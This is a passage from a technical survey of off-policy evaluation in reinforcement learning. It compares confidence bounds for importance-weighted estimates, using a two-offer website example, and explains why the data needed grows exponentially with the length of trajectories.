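$$\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{c\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

If c = √(nM/ln(1/δ)), all three terms are multiples of √(M ln(1/δ)/n). In the example, c is about 91, so the rare trajectory adds 0.009 to the estimate instead of 0.055.

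Metelli and colleagues wanted a smooth alternative to capping, because algorithms that improve a policy by gradient steps need a formula they can differentiate. They replace each weight w with

$$\frac{w}{1-\kappa+\kappa w},$$

which lies between w and 1 and never exceeds 1/κ. With κ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(3Mn)), the error is at most

$$(2+\sqrt 3)\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}} \approx 3.05\sqrt{\frac{M\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

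with probability at least 1 − δ. The larger constant matters in practice. At δ = 0.05 this width is about 20% larger than Cantelli's, and it becomes the smaller of the two only when δ is below about 3%.

The evaluator has to know M to set κ. Estimating M by averaging the squared weights in the sample is unreliable, because most samples in the example lack the rare trajectory and would give an estimate of about 1. The 2021 paper instead finds κ by solving an equation involving only corrected weights. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − 2δ, but only once n passes a threshold that depends on the mean cubed weight. An evaluator who doesn't know that mean can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

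Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, showed that every estimator's worst-case error depends on M. They consider two environments that differ only in the return from one rare event. With probability 2δ the data don't contain the event and look the same in both environments, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. For M of at least 3 and returns between −1 and 1, the error there is at least 0.41√(M ln(1/δ)/n) with probability δ. A better method can therefore reduce the constant, but removing M or the logarithm requires using more structure than the two distributions provide.

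Their results also cover cases where M is infinite but the mean of w^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2. The best possible error in these cases shrinks as n^(−(α−1)/α). For α = 1.5, it shrinks as one over the cube root of n, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The weighted estimate is a weighted average of the returns, so it stays between 0 and 1, but the rare trajectory would still have about 5% of the total weight. Metelli and colleagues (2025) prove that the weighted estimate's error, too, can grow as 1/√δ.

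*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless derives a lower bound for it whose width depends on the weights in the data. The paper studies *contextual bandits*, the special case of a single decision, in which the system sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward.

The difficulty is that the terms of the weighted estimate are not independent. Changing one weight changes the denominator, and with it every record's share of the total. The Efron–Stein approach replaces independence between terms with a weaker requirement, that the *records* are independent. It measures how much the estimate can move when one record at a time is swapped for a fresh one. Let Z be the sum of the weights, w′_k a fresh weight drawn for the same context as record k, and Z^{(k)} the sum after the swap.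 The measure of variability is

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{w_k}{Z}+\frac{w'_k}{Z^{(k)}}\right)^2\right],$$

where the expectation holds the contexts and the first k weights fixed and averages over the rest. U is the average of V over all the weights, given the contexts. With x = ln(2/δ), which must be at least 2, the bound is

$$v(\pi) \ge B\,(\hat v_{\text{wtd}}-\varepsilon) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}, \qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{2(V+U)\left(x+\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\tfrac{V}{U}\right)\right)},$$

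with negative values replaced by zero. The factor B, at most 1, corrects for bias. It becomes small when removing a single record could leave little total weight.

The evaluator can calculate V, U and B by simulation. The contexts are in the records and both policies are known, so a computer can draw new actions for the same visitors and compute their weights without knowing any rewards. This works only because there is one decision; in a longer trajectory, a new action would lead to states that nobody recorded. The theorem also assumes that exactly one action per context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. That suits a classification task but not a website where a visitor might click on either advertisement.

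The constants are also large. If the two policies are identical, V and U both equal 4/n, and the width at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 is about 0.094. Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of 0.012 for the same data.

### Logarithmic smoothing

In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) derived a family of bounds that covers many ways of shrinking large weights, then chose the estimator that gives the tightest bound. If the bound uses only the first two moments of the data, the best choice is to cap each importance-weighted return X_i at 1/λ for a chosen constant λ, much as the truncated bound does. If it uses all the moments, the best choice is to leave the weights unchanged, and the bound itself replaces each X_i with (1/λ) ln(1 + λX_i).

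With λ = 0.01, an importance-weighted return of 1 counts as almost 1, 10 counts as 9.5, 100 counts as 69 and 1,000 counts as 240. A larger return still increases the estimate more, but each additional unit adds less.

There is a short proof of the bound:

1. Fix λ > 0 before seeing the data. Since the X_i are independent with expectation at most v(π), the expectation of the product of all the factors (1 + λX_i) is at most (1 + λv(π))^n.
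2. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. This is Markov's inequality.
3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the product is at most (1 + λv(π))^n/δ. Solving for v(π) gives

$$v(\pi) \ge \frac1\lambda\left[\left(\delta\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda X_i)\right)^{1/n}-1\right].$$

The bound requires only non-negative values, with no b, no M and no sample variance. For any data set, its width is at most

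$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i^2 + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

If S is the mean of the X_i², the minimum of this expression over λ is √(2S ln(1/δ)/n). This width depends on δ through ln(1/δ), and it has a smaller constant than the smooth correction above because S is typically no larger than M.

In the *frequent tens* case from the previous section, 5.3% of importance-weighted returns are 10 and the rest are 0. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, logarithmic smoothing gives a width of 0.054, compared with 0.071 for the truncated bound. In the *rare hundreds* case, where the four earlier bounds all failed, the true mean is 0.05. Logarithmic smoothing gives a lower bound of 0.005 if the data contain five weighted returns of 100, but no useful bound if they contain four.

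Sakhi and colleagues set λ = 1/√n in their evaluation experiments. At δ = 0.05, this is close to the best value when S is about 6, as it is in these two cases. If S were 470, the best λ would be about one-ninth as large. As with the truncation threshold, the evaluator has to choose λ without using the data that go into the bound.

They also compared bounds on classification data sets turned into single-decision problems, where choosing the right label usually earns a reward. The table gives results for one data set, kropt, as the gap between the bound and the true value, divided by the true value. *Implicit exploration* is an earlier method that adds a constant to the behaviour policy's probability in the denominator of each weight.

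| Records | Self-normalised | Empirical Bernstein, capped weights | Implicit exploration | Two-moment bound, capped | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

Logarithmic smoothing with 4,096 records comes closer to the true value than empirical Bernstein with 16,384. Its advantage over implicit exploration is much smaller, though Sakhi and colleagues prove that it is never looser at the same λ. Logarithmic smoothing was also the tightest method across about 500 combinations of data sets, policies and noise levels. The self-normalised bound did worst on kropt, although Kuzborskij and colleagues found it tighter than its main competitors in their own experiments. The kropt test is not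 an entirely fair test of that bound, because it adds noise to the rewards, which violates the assumption of one correct action per context.

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to data that arrive in batches, with the policy retrained between batches. It notes that the original guarantee for learned policies contains a variance-like term that doesn't vanish even when the behaviour policy is already the best available.

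### Checking the data as they arrive

A site that recalculates its bound every month needs a stronger guarantee than one that calculates it once. A *confidence sequence* is a series of lower bounds L_1, L_2, … such that

$$\Pr\big(L_t \le v(\pi)\ \text{for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

An ordinary bound guarantees only that each L_t, taken alone, is correct with probability 1 − δ. If the site plans exactly 12 checks, it can correct for this by giving each check an error allowance of δ/12. At δ = 0.05, this makes Hoeffding's width 35% larger and Cantelli's three and a half times as large, because Cantelli's width scales with 1/√δ. The correction doesn't help a site that wants to keep checking until the answer is clear.

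The betting method from the previous section does allow this. Suppose each visitor to the website comes once. The importance-weighted return X is 1.6 for a click on A, 0.4 for a click on B and 0 for no click. The gambler bets against the claim that the new policy's value is 0.5, using a stake of 0.5. Each visitor multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + 0.5(X − 0.5), which is 1.55 for a click on A, 0.95 for a click on B and 0.75 for no click. Suppose the first five visitors click on A, don't click, click on A, click on B and click on A. The gambler's wealth starts at 1 and becomes 1.55, then 1.16, 1.80, 1.71 and 2.65.

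If the value is 0.5, the average multiplier is 1, and the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. If visitors click on A 90% of the time and on B 50% of the time, the true value is 0.82. The wealth then grows by about 10% per visitor and typically reaches 20 after about 30 visitors. At that point, the evaluator can permanently rule out 0.5 and everything below it.

Logarithmic smoothing turns out to be a special case of this game. With a stake of λ/(1 + λm) against each candidate value m, the wealth after n records is

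$$\frac{\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda X_i)}{(1+\lambda m)^n},$$

and the smallest m that keeps it below 1/δ is exactly the logarithmic-smoothing bound. The bound therefore remains valid under repeated checks, as long as λ never changes. But a fixed λ suits only one sample size. For frequent tens, λ = 0.01 gives a width of 0.054 at 10,000 trajectories but still 0.024 at a million, where λ = 0.001 would give 0.0055. More data would hardly help, because with λ = 0.01 the width levels off just below 0.024. Betting methods avoid this by adjusting the stake as they go, using only earlier records.

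A bound that must hold under unlimited checking has to be wider than one checked only once. If its width shrinks exactly as 1/√t, repeated checks will eventually find the bound above the true value, however large the constant. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a confidence sequence whose width can shrink as √(ln ln t / t), provided that the squared importance-weighted rewards have a finite mean. The extra factor hardly grows, since ln ln t is 2.2 at 10,000 records and 2.6 at a million. In practice, unlimited checking therefore widens the bound mostly by a constant factor, which depends on how well the gambler bets.

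Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, improved the betting by having the gambler bet on w − 1 as well as on the importance-weighted reward. The weights have an expected value of 1, so if they average 1.1 in the data, the estimate is probably too high. They tested this on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records, with a mean squared weight of 10. At a nominal 95%, the coverage rate approached 95% from above. Without the bet on w − 1 it stayed higher, so those bounds were wider than necessary.

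In further simulations they compared the width of their sequences with that of an approximate interval valid only at a single sample size. They described their sequences as "not too far away" from it, but had no theorem for the width. Their method processed 500,000 records in 32 seconds, while a slightly tighter version that chose separate bets for 200 candidate values took almost three hours.

A prediction of each reward can also tighten the bound. The gambler bets on the importance-weighted reward minus a correction that has zero mean and cancels much of the noise when the prediction is good. On a data set of handwritten digits, this made the lower bound much better but the upper bound somewhat worse. Splitting the money between a gambler who uses the prediction and one who doesn't gave lower and upper bounds that were each nearly as good as the better gambler's. Logarithmic smoothing can't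 use such a correction directly, because the correction can make the values negative.

The same paper applies the method to *gated deployment*, in which the behaviour policy keeps running while the evaluator maintains a confidence sequence for the difference v(π) − v(β). The new policy goes live only when the lower bound on that difference rises above zero. In the digits test, the new policy was better by about 0.17, and the lower bound rose above zero after 657 records at δ = 0.01. An A/B test, which runs both policies side by side, needed 440 records, 220 of them from the new policy. Off-policy evaluation took about 50% more data but did not expose anyone to an unproven policy. The behaviour policy in this test gave every action a probability of at least 1%, which kept every weight at or below 100.

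Unlike the method of Karampatziakis and colleagues, that of Waudby-Smith and colleagues does not require a known maximum weight. It also allows the behaviour policy to change in response to the data, as it does when a learning algorithm is running. It excludes algorithms that choose actions without randomness, because these give the other actions no chance of being chosen. If rewards drift over time, the method can still bound the new policy's average value over the recorded period. Researchers have since used betting to learn policies as well, as in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025).

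### Treating a trajectory as one decision

The self-normalised, logarithmic-smoothing and betting papers prove their results for single decisions. The divergence bounds apply to any two distributions, including distributions over trajectories.

Like the basic betting bound, logarithmic smoothing applies to trajectories without a new proof, because the evaluator can treat the whole sequence of actions as a single action with weight w and reward G. The self-normalised bound isn't usable for trajectories because of the simulation problem described above.

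The bound stays valid, but M still depends on the horizon. If the mean squared ratio at each step is at most m in every state, M is at most m^H. In the website example, the mean squared ratio is 1.36 in every state, so M is exactly 1.36^H. The table gives the approximate number of trajectories needed for a width of 0.05 at δ = 0.05. These numbers are for the worst case, in which every return is 1, and for an evaluator who uses the known M to choose κ and λ.

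| Bound | 3 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 10,000 | 88 billion |
| Cantelli | 19,000 | 3.6 million |
| Smooth correction of the weights | 28,000 | 5.2 million |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 6,000 | 1.1 million |

When each visitor makes three visits, avoiding the largest weight doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, and can increase it, unless the evaluator uses logarithmic smoothing. At 20 visits, it reduces the requirement by a factor of more than 10,000, but a million trajectories is still a lot for a website where each visitor makes so few visits.

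*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows the same dependence when estimating the whole distribution of returns. For large n, the error of its importance-sampling estimate is at most a constant times √(M/n), where M is the mean squared weight of the full trajectory. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no estimator of that distribution can improve on this error by more than a constant factor.

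## Why longer trajectories need exponentially more data

The bounds in the previous two sections all get wider as the importance weights become more uneven. Every extra decision multiplies the weight by another ratio, so the mean squared weight M grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Some of this growth comes from the way importance sampling uses the records, and a better estimator can remove it. The rest limits every method unless the evaluator knows something about how the environment works.

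### The website at 10, 20 and 50 visits

On the website, where the behaviour policy chooses A or B with equal probability, each A multiplies the weight by 1.6 and each B by 0.4, so M is 1.36^H. The table shows how quickly the weights spread out as the number of visits grows.

| Visits | Median weight | Largest weight | M | Effective size of a million trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 110 | 22 | 46,000 |
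| 20 | 0.012 | 12,000 | 469 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 16 billion | 4.8 million | 0.2 |

By this rule of thumb, a million records of 50 visits each provide less information about the new policy than a single visitor who uses the site under it.

### Why the estimate usually comes out too low

The weights average 1 at every horizon, but the typical weight shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. A visitor who saw A and B equally often has a weight of (1.6 × 0.4)^(H/2), or 0.8^H. A few very large weights keep the average at 1. At 50 visits, visitors who saw A at least 40 times supply 58% of the average weight, but under the coin only one visitor in 84,000 sees A that often.

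Suppose the site has 10,000 records of 50 visits, and every return is 1, so the target policy's value is also 1. About 64% of such data sets contain nobody who saw A more than 38 times. In these data sets, the whole-trajectory estimate averages 0.29, less than a third of the true value. It also looks fairly precise, because the standard error calculated from the sample is about 0.11, when the real standard error is about 22. The effective sample size calculated from the sample is about 7, which gives some warning, but the correct figure is 0.002. The estimate is unbiased only because other data sets give values that are far too high. One visitor who saw A 45 times would raise the estimate to about 1,600.

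Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of records needed to make such an error unlikely depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the behaviour distribution. This is the average logarithm of the weight over trajectories that the target policy would produce. If the divergence is D, a sample of roughly e^D is both necessary and sufficient for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability. One of their examples compares two binomial distributions, which is the website problem in another form. In the website problem, D is 0.193 per visit, so the required sample grows as 1.21^H instead of 1.36^H, reaching about 47 at 20 visits and 15,000 at 50.

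These figures are rough because the logarithm of the weight varies between trajectories, which at 50 visits blurs the threshold by a factor of about 50 in each direction. Chatterjee and Diaconis also say they did not try to find error bounds tight enough for practitioners. Their result shows that a calculation based on the variance can greatly overstate the data needed for a good *estimate*, but it doesn't give the evaluator a lower confidence bound. M still determines the mean squared error, so *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses it to set the sample size when accuracy has to hold for every bounded function.

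The weighted estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights, has essentially the same threshold. It is exactly right in the example above because every return is 1. But a sample well below the threshold usually contains only low-weight trajectories. If those trajectories have a return of 1 and all others have 0, the weighted estimate from such a sample is exactly 1, whatever the true value.

Estimating the probability of a rare event to within a given percentage of its true value takes even more data, because the threshold then depends on the divergence of the target policy's distribution conditional on the event. Suppose a visitor complains only after seeing A on all 20 visits. Under the target policy this happens to 1.2% of visitors, but the threshold is 2^20, or about a million records, instead of 47. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this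 result into a single necessary and sufficient condition.

### Exponential growth outside the example

The website is unusually simple, since its behaviour policy ignores the visitor's state. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved that the variance grows exponentially in a much wider class of problems. They make three assumptions:

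- Under the behaviour policy, the sequence of states and actions keeps returning to every part of the state space and doesn't settle into a fixed cycle.
- When the sequence wanders far from its usual region, it tends to come back at a steady rate.
- The ratio of the two policies' action probabilities is bounded above and stays away from zero.

The first result is that the weight of almost every trajectory shrinks like e^(−cH) as H grows. Here c is the average divergence between the two policies at a single step, this time over the states and actions that the *behaviour* policy produces. For the website, e^(−c) is 0.8, which matches the median weight in the table.

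The second result bounds the variance from both sides. For the whole-trajectory estimate from a single record, with returns between 0 and 1 and H large enough,

$$\frac{v(\pi)^2}{4}\,e^{\kappa H} - v(\pi)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}(wG) \;\le\; m^H - v(\pi)^2.$$

Here m is the largest mean squared ratio in any state, which is 1.36 for the website. The rate κ is proportional to c², so it increases with the distance between the policies. It also depends on how quickly the effect of the environment's past states fades. Using n trajectories divides both sides by n.

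To see why the lower bound holds, let p be the probability that a record's importance-weighted return exceeds half the true value, v(π). Records at or below that level contribute at most half of the mean, so the others contribute at least v(π)/2, and their average must be at least v(π)/(2p). The mean of the squares is then at least p × (v(π)/(2p))², or v(π)²/(4p). As trajectories get longer, almost all weights shrink exponentially, so p does too, and the variance must grow.

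The argument proves that the growth is exponential but can greatly underestimate the rate. In the 50-visit example, p is 1.6%, so the mean square must be at least 15, but it is actually 4.8 million. κ also contains constants that describe the environment, so an evaluator can't calculate it from the records. The upper bound is easier to use because m depends only on the two policies.

### When weighting each decision separately helps

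The per-decision estimate gives early rewards moderate weights, but it still weights a reward at the last step by the full product. Suppose every visit produces a click with probability 1/2, whichever offer the site shows, and the return is the share of visits with a click. Per-decision weighting then reduces the variance by a factor of about 15 at 20 visits and about 90 at 50. This factor grows roughly as H², too slowly to offset the exponential growth of 1.36^H.

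Liu and colleagues give conditions for both outcomes. The variance of the per-decision estimate still grows exponentially if later rewards count nearly as much as earlier ones and the target policy's expected reward doesn't shrink exponentially over time. A website with a steady click rate meets both conditions.

If late rewards count for little, the variance grows no faster than H² for rewards on their original scale. A *discount factor* γ multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1). The H² limit holds if γ times the largest ratio is at most 1, which for the website means a γ of at most 0.625. A second upper bound in the same theorem uses the mean squared ratio and allows a γ of up to 0.857. With γ at 0.857, a click on the 15th visit counts about 12% as much as a click on the first. Such discounting avoids exponential growth by mostly ignoring the later part of the trajectory, so it is only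 appropriate if the site doesn't value later clicks.

Over short horizons, per-decision weighting can even increase the variance. Liu and colleagues built a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.12 for the whole-trajectory estimate and 0.245 for the per-decision estimate. A version with the website's two policies shows how this happens. Let the rewards be as follows:

| Offers shown | First reward | Second reward | Whole-trajectory value | Per-decision value |
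|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| A, B | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| B, A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The whole-trajectory method gets the target policy's value, 0.16, exactly from any single record, because small weights offset large returns. Weighting the two rewards separately loses this exact offset. In this example, the target policy prefers the offer that earns less. Liu and colleagues prove that per-decision weighting can't increase the variance if the weights and the weighted rewards are positively correlated. They expect this correlation when the target policy favours trajectories with high rewards, as a policy worth deploying should.

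### A problem that defeats every estimator

The results so far concern particular estimators. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) constructs a problem in which the weighted estimate also fails. At each step, the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. A trajectory earns a reward of 1 at the end if it contains only the first action, and 0 otherwise. The target policy always chooses the first action, so its value is 1.

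Only one trajectory in 2^H matches the target policy, and its weight is 2^H. The per-decision estimate therefore has a variance of (2^H − 1)/n. Until a matching trajectory appears, all the weights are zero and the weighted estimate is undefined, so Guo and colleagues set it to 0. After that, the estimate is exactly 1. With 20 steps, an even chance of at least one match requires about 727,000 trajectories.

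These are worst-case results for two estimators, and both come from this one problem. But until some trajectory reaches the end of the path, the data contain no information about the reward there, so any method, not just these two, can only guess it.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, turned this observation into a theorem about every estimator, biased or unbiased, at every sample size. They begin with a single decision. For a set of actions S, let π(S) be the probability that the target policy chooses from S, and let p_n(S) be the probability that no action in S appears in n records. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least

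$$\frac14\max\left\{\max_S\,\pi(S)^2\,p_n(S),\ \frac{V_1}{n}\right\}, \qquad V_1=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)}\,\sigma^2(a),$$

where σ²(a) is the largest noise variance allowed for the reward of action a. The first term covers actions missing from the data, and rests on the same kind of argument as the 2025 lower bound of Metelli and colleagues, with two environments that differ only on S. The second term covers noise in the rewards that the data do contain.

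Li and colleagues extend the result to longer horizons by treating each complete sequence of states and actions as one action. In Guo and colleagues' problem, S is the single rewarded sequence, and any estimator's worst-case error is at least (1 − 2^(−H))^n/4 for n trajectories of H steps. With 727,000 trajectories of 20 steps, this bound is still about 1/8. If the noise variance is σ² for every sequence, V₁ equals σ²M, so the second term also grows exponentially with H.

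The theorem concerns the worst case over possible rewards. Treating each sequence as a single action makes that case very hard, because a record of one sequence then provides no information about any other. Li and colleagues assume that the evaluator already knows how states follow one another, so the difficulty comes from the rewards alone. They say that the exponential dependence is unavoidable in some problems, so others may need less data.

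The same paper also shows that plain importance sampling has a larger error than necessary. For a single decision, its mean squared error is (V₁ + V₂)/n, where V₁ comes from noise in the rewards and V₂ is the variance of the weight times the action's average reward. Averaging each action's rewards separately, then combining the averages using the target policy's probabilities, removes V₂ as n grows. In the example with 10,000 visitors, every return was 1, so V₁ was zero and the entire error came from V₂.

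### A limit that doesn't depend on the worst case

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether an ordinary problem is hard. Jiang and Li addressed this question with a Cramér–Rao bound, which is a lower limit on the variance of every *unbiased* estimator for a given problem. They assume that the evaluator doesn't know which details of the past can be ignored, so the state has to be the entire history. For simplicity, they also assume that all the reward comes at the end and that observations and actions are discrete.

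Let V(s_t) be the return that the target policy can expect, given the history up to step t. Each new observation raises or lowers this expectation. With w_{1:t−1} for the weight of the earlier choices, no unbiased estimator has a variance below

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where Var_t is the variance given everything before the observation at step t, and step H + 1 reveals the final reward. An unpredictable event therefore costs more the later it happens, because more squared ratios multiply it.

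Suppose each visitor decides at the end whether to open an account, and opens one with probability 1/2 whatever the site showed. The expected return stays at 1/2 until that decision, and the decision's variance is 1/4. The bound is therefore 1.36^H/(4n), or 117/n at 20 visits and 1.2 million/n at 50. If the site ran the target policy itself, the variance would be 0.25/n. The advertisements have no effect in this example, but the evaluator doesn't know that and needs an estimator that would be unbiased whatever their effect.

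The restriction to unbiased estimators matters because an evaluator who always answered 0.5 would have no variance. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) largely removes this restriction. Its bound covers all *regular* estimators, meaning those whose behavior doesn't change sharply when the environment changes by too little to detect from the data. It also covers any estimator at all, if the estimator is judged by its worst error over environments very close to the true one. Unlike the theorem of Li and colleagues, this bound holds only in the limit as n grows, not at a fixed sample size.

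Kallus and Uehara found that the best possible error generally grows exponentially with the horizon if the future may depend on the whole history. If the future depends only on the current state and action, which is the *Markov property*, the growth is generally polynomial. The error of a method designed to work without this property grows exponentially even when the environment is Markov.

The limit still applies when there are few states if the records don't show them. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructed two environments in which an agent moves along one of two identical-looking lanes. Continuing at the first step leads to a different lane in each environment. Later, the agent can continue in its lane or pass through a gate to a fixed lane. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other.

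The target policy always continues, so its value depends on where the first step led. The behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6, but its choice depends on which gate the agent used last. Once a trajectory passes through a gate, it carries no information about the first step. With a horizon of 24, only about one trajectory in 22,500 avoids all the gates.

Jajoo derived the best possible estimator for this pair of environments and calculated how many trajectories it needs to come within 1/8 of the true value 90% of the time. That number grows as 1.5^H, where H is the horizon, from 43 at a horizon of 4 to 143,982 at a horizon of 24. Seven trajectories from the target policy would be enough at any horizon, as would four from the behaviour policy if the records showed the agent's lane after the first step. The result applies to every estimator, even one that knows both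 candidate environments in full, but the environments were designed as a worst case.

### What a perfect model removes

One reply is that modern estimators don't rely on the weights alone. The *doubly robust* estimator combines importance sampling with a model that predicts future rewards. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to trajectories. Let Q̂(s, a) be the model's prediction of the remaining return after action a in state s, and let V̂(s) be the average of these predictions under the target policy. With ρ_t for the ratio of action probabilities at step t, the estimator works backwards from X_{H+1} = 0:

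$$X_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + X_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimate is the average of X_1 over all trajectories. At each step, it starts from the model's prediction and uses the weight only to correct the prediction's error. If the evaluator knows the behaviour policy and fits the model on separate data, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the model is. If the model always predicts zero, the estimate is the same as the per-decision estimate.

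Write Δ for the model's error, Q̂ − Q, where Q is the true expected return. Jiang and Li proved that the variance at step t, given the earlier history, is

$$\mathrm{Var}_t(X_t) = \mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big) + \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}_t(\rho_t\Delta \mid s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(r_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(X_{t+1})\big].$$

The four terms come from the uncertainty about which state comes next, the model's error, the noise in the reward, and everything that happens later. A perfect model makes Δ zero, so it removes the second term. Substituting the formula into itself from the first step to the last leaves

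$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(V(s_t))\big]+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w_{1:t}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(r_t)\big].$$

The squared weights remain, but they now multiply only the part of the return that no model could predict, such as whether a particular person clicks today.

The table applies the formula to the website with a click probability of 1/2 at every visit. The variances are for one trajectory and have to be divided by n.

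| Visits | Running the target policy | Whole-trajectory | Per-decision | Doubly robust, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 123 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.2 million | 13,600 | 1,800 |

The perfect model reduces the per-decision variance by a factor of about seven at both 20 and 50 visits, but the variance still grows at the same rate. Improving an imperfect model doesn't help much either, because the model's error contributes to the variance only through its square. At 20 visits, a model whose predictions are all 10% too high adds only about 0.07 to the variance of 1.1.

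For problems where the state is the whole history, Jiang and Li showed that the variance with a perfect model equals their Cramér–Rao bound, so no unbiased estimator can do better without further knowledge. An evaluator who knew that the model was perfect could use its predictions and ignore the weights. The weighted correction protects against errors in the model, and the remaining variance comes from including that correction.

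The reply is much stronger when outcomes are predictable. If the state and action fully determine the reward and the next state, a perfect model leaves only the variation between starting states, and the exponential growth disappears. Mountain car, one of the tasks on which Jiang and Li tested the estimator, has deterministic dynamics. Good results on it are therefore little evidence that the estimator would work well for customers or patients, whose responses are partly random.

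Jiang and Li also describe a version that removes the randomness of state transitions, for evaluators who can model the transitions accurately but not the rewards. It is biased if the modelled transition probabilities are wrong. If their total error is at most 0.01 in every situation and returns lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case bias over 20 steps is 0.2, which is too much for most deployment decisions.

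In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) extended the doubly robust estimator with self-normalised weights and a way to mix it with the model's own estimate. The resulting estimators often had mean squared errors orders of magnitude below those of earlier methods. But Guo and colleagues, including Thomas and Brunskill, warn that over long horizons such methods either have high variance or rely entirely on the model, which may be badly biased. In their survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) likewise conclude that the weighted and doubly robust estimators need broadly the same amount of data as plain importance sampling.

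### Fewer decisions or smaller changes

The exponent in m^H counts only the decisions on which the two policies differ. If they agree in some state, the ratio there is 1 and the weight doesn't change. A trajectory with 20 visits in which the policies differ on only five therefore has an M of 1.36^5, or 4.7, instead of 469.

Guo and colleagues apply this fact to *options*, which are fixed routines that run for several steps. If both policies choose among the same routines and each routine lasts at least J steps, the worst-case growth falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J). For example, a site could pick an offer once and show it for four visits in a row. Both policies have to choose offers this way, so the site must adopt the routine before it collects the data.

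*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) reduces the exponent after the data are collected by omitting the ratios from states where the choice of action makes little difference to the return. The exponent is then the largest number of remaining states in any trajectory. Omitting them introduces a bias equal to the covariance between the omitted ratios and the rest of the importance-weighted return. The bias is zero if the actions in those states have no effect on what follows. If the evaluator has to judge this from the same limited data, the lower confidence bound is no longer exact.

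The site could also propose a smaller change. If the target policy shows A with probability p instead of 0.8, the mean squared ratio is 1 + (2p − 1)². Jiang and Xie note that the growth stops being exponential if the largest ratio at each step is within about 1/H of 1. With 50 visits and a ratio of 1.02, the site could show A 51% of the time, and the largest weight would be 2.7. If the limit of 2.7 applied to the mean squared weight M instead, the site could show A up to 57% of the time. In general, limiting M lets p differ from 1/2 by an amount proportional to 1/√H.

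Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, studied how delays in Uber's food-delivery service affect customers in the long run, using records that don't show customers' satisfaction or plans. They note that in such cases the variance of generic methods, including doubly robust ones, generally grows exponentially with the horizon. They therefore estimate only the *rate* at which average results would change if delays became slightly more common.

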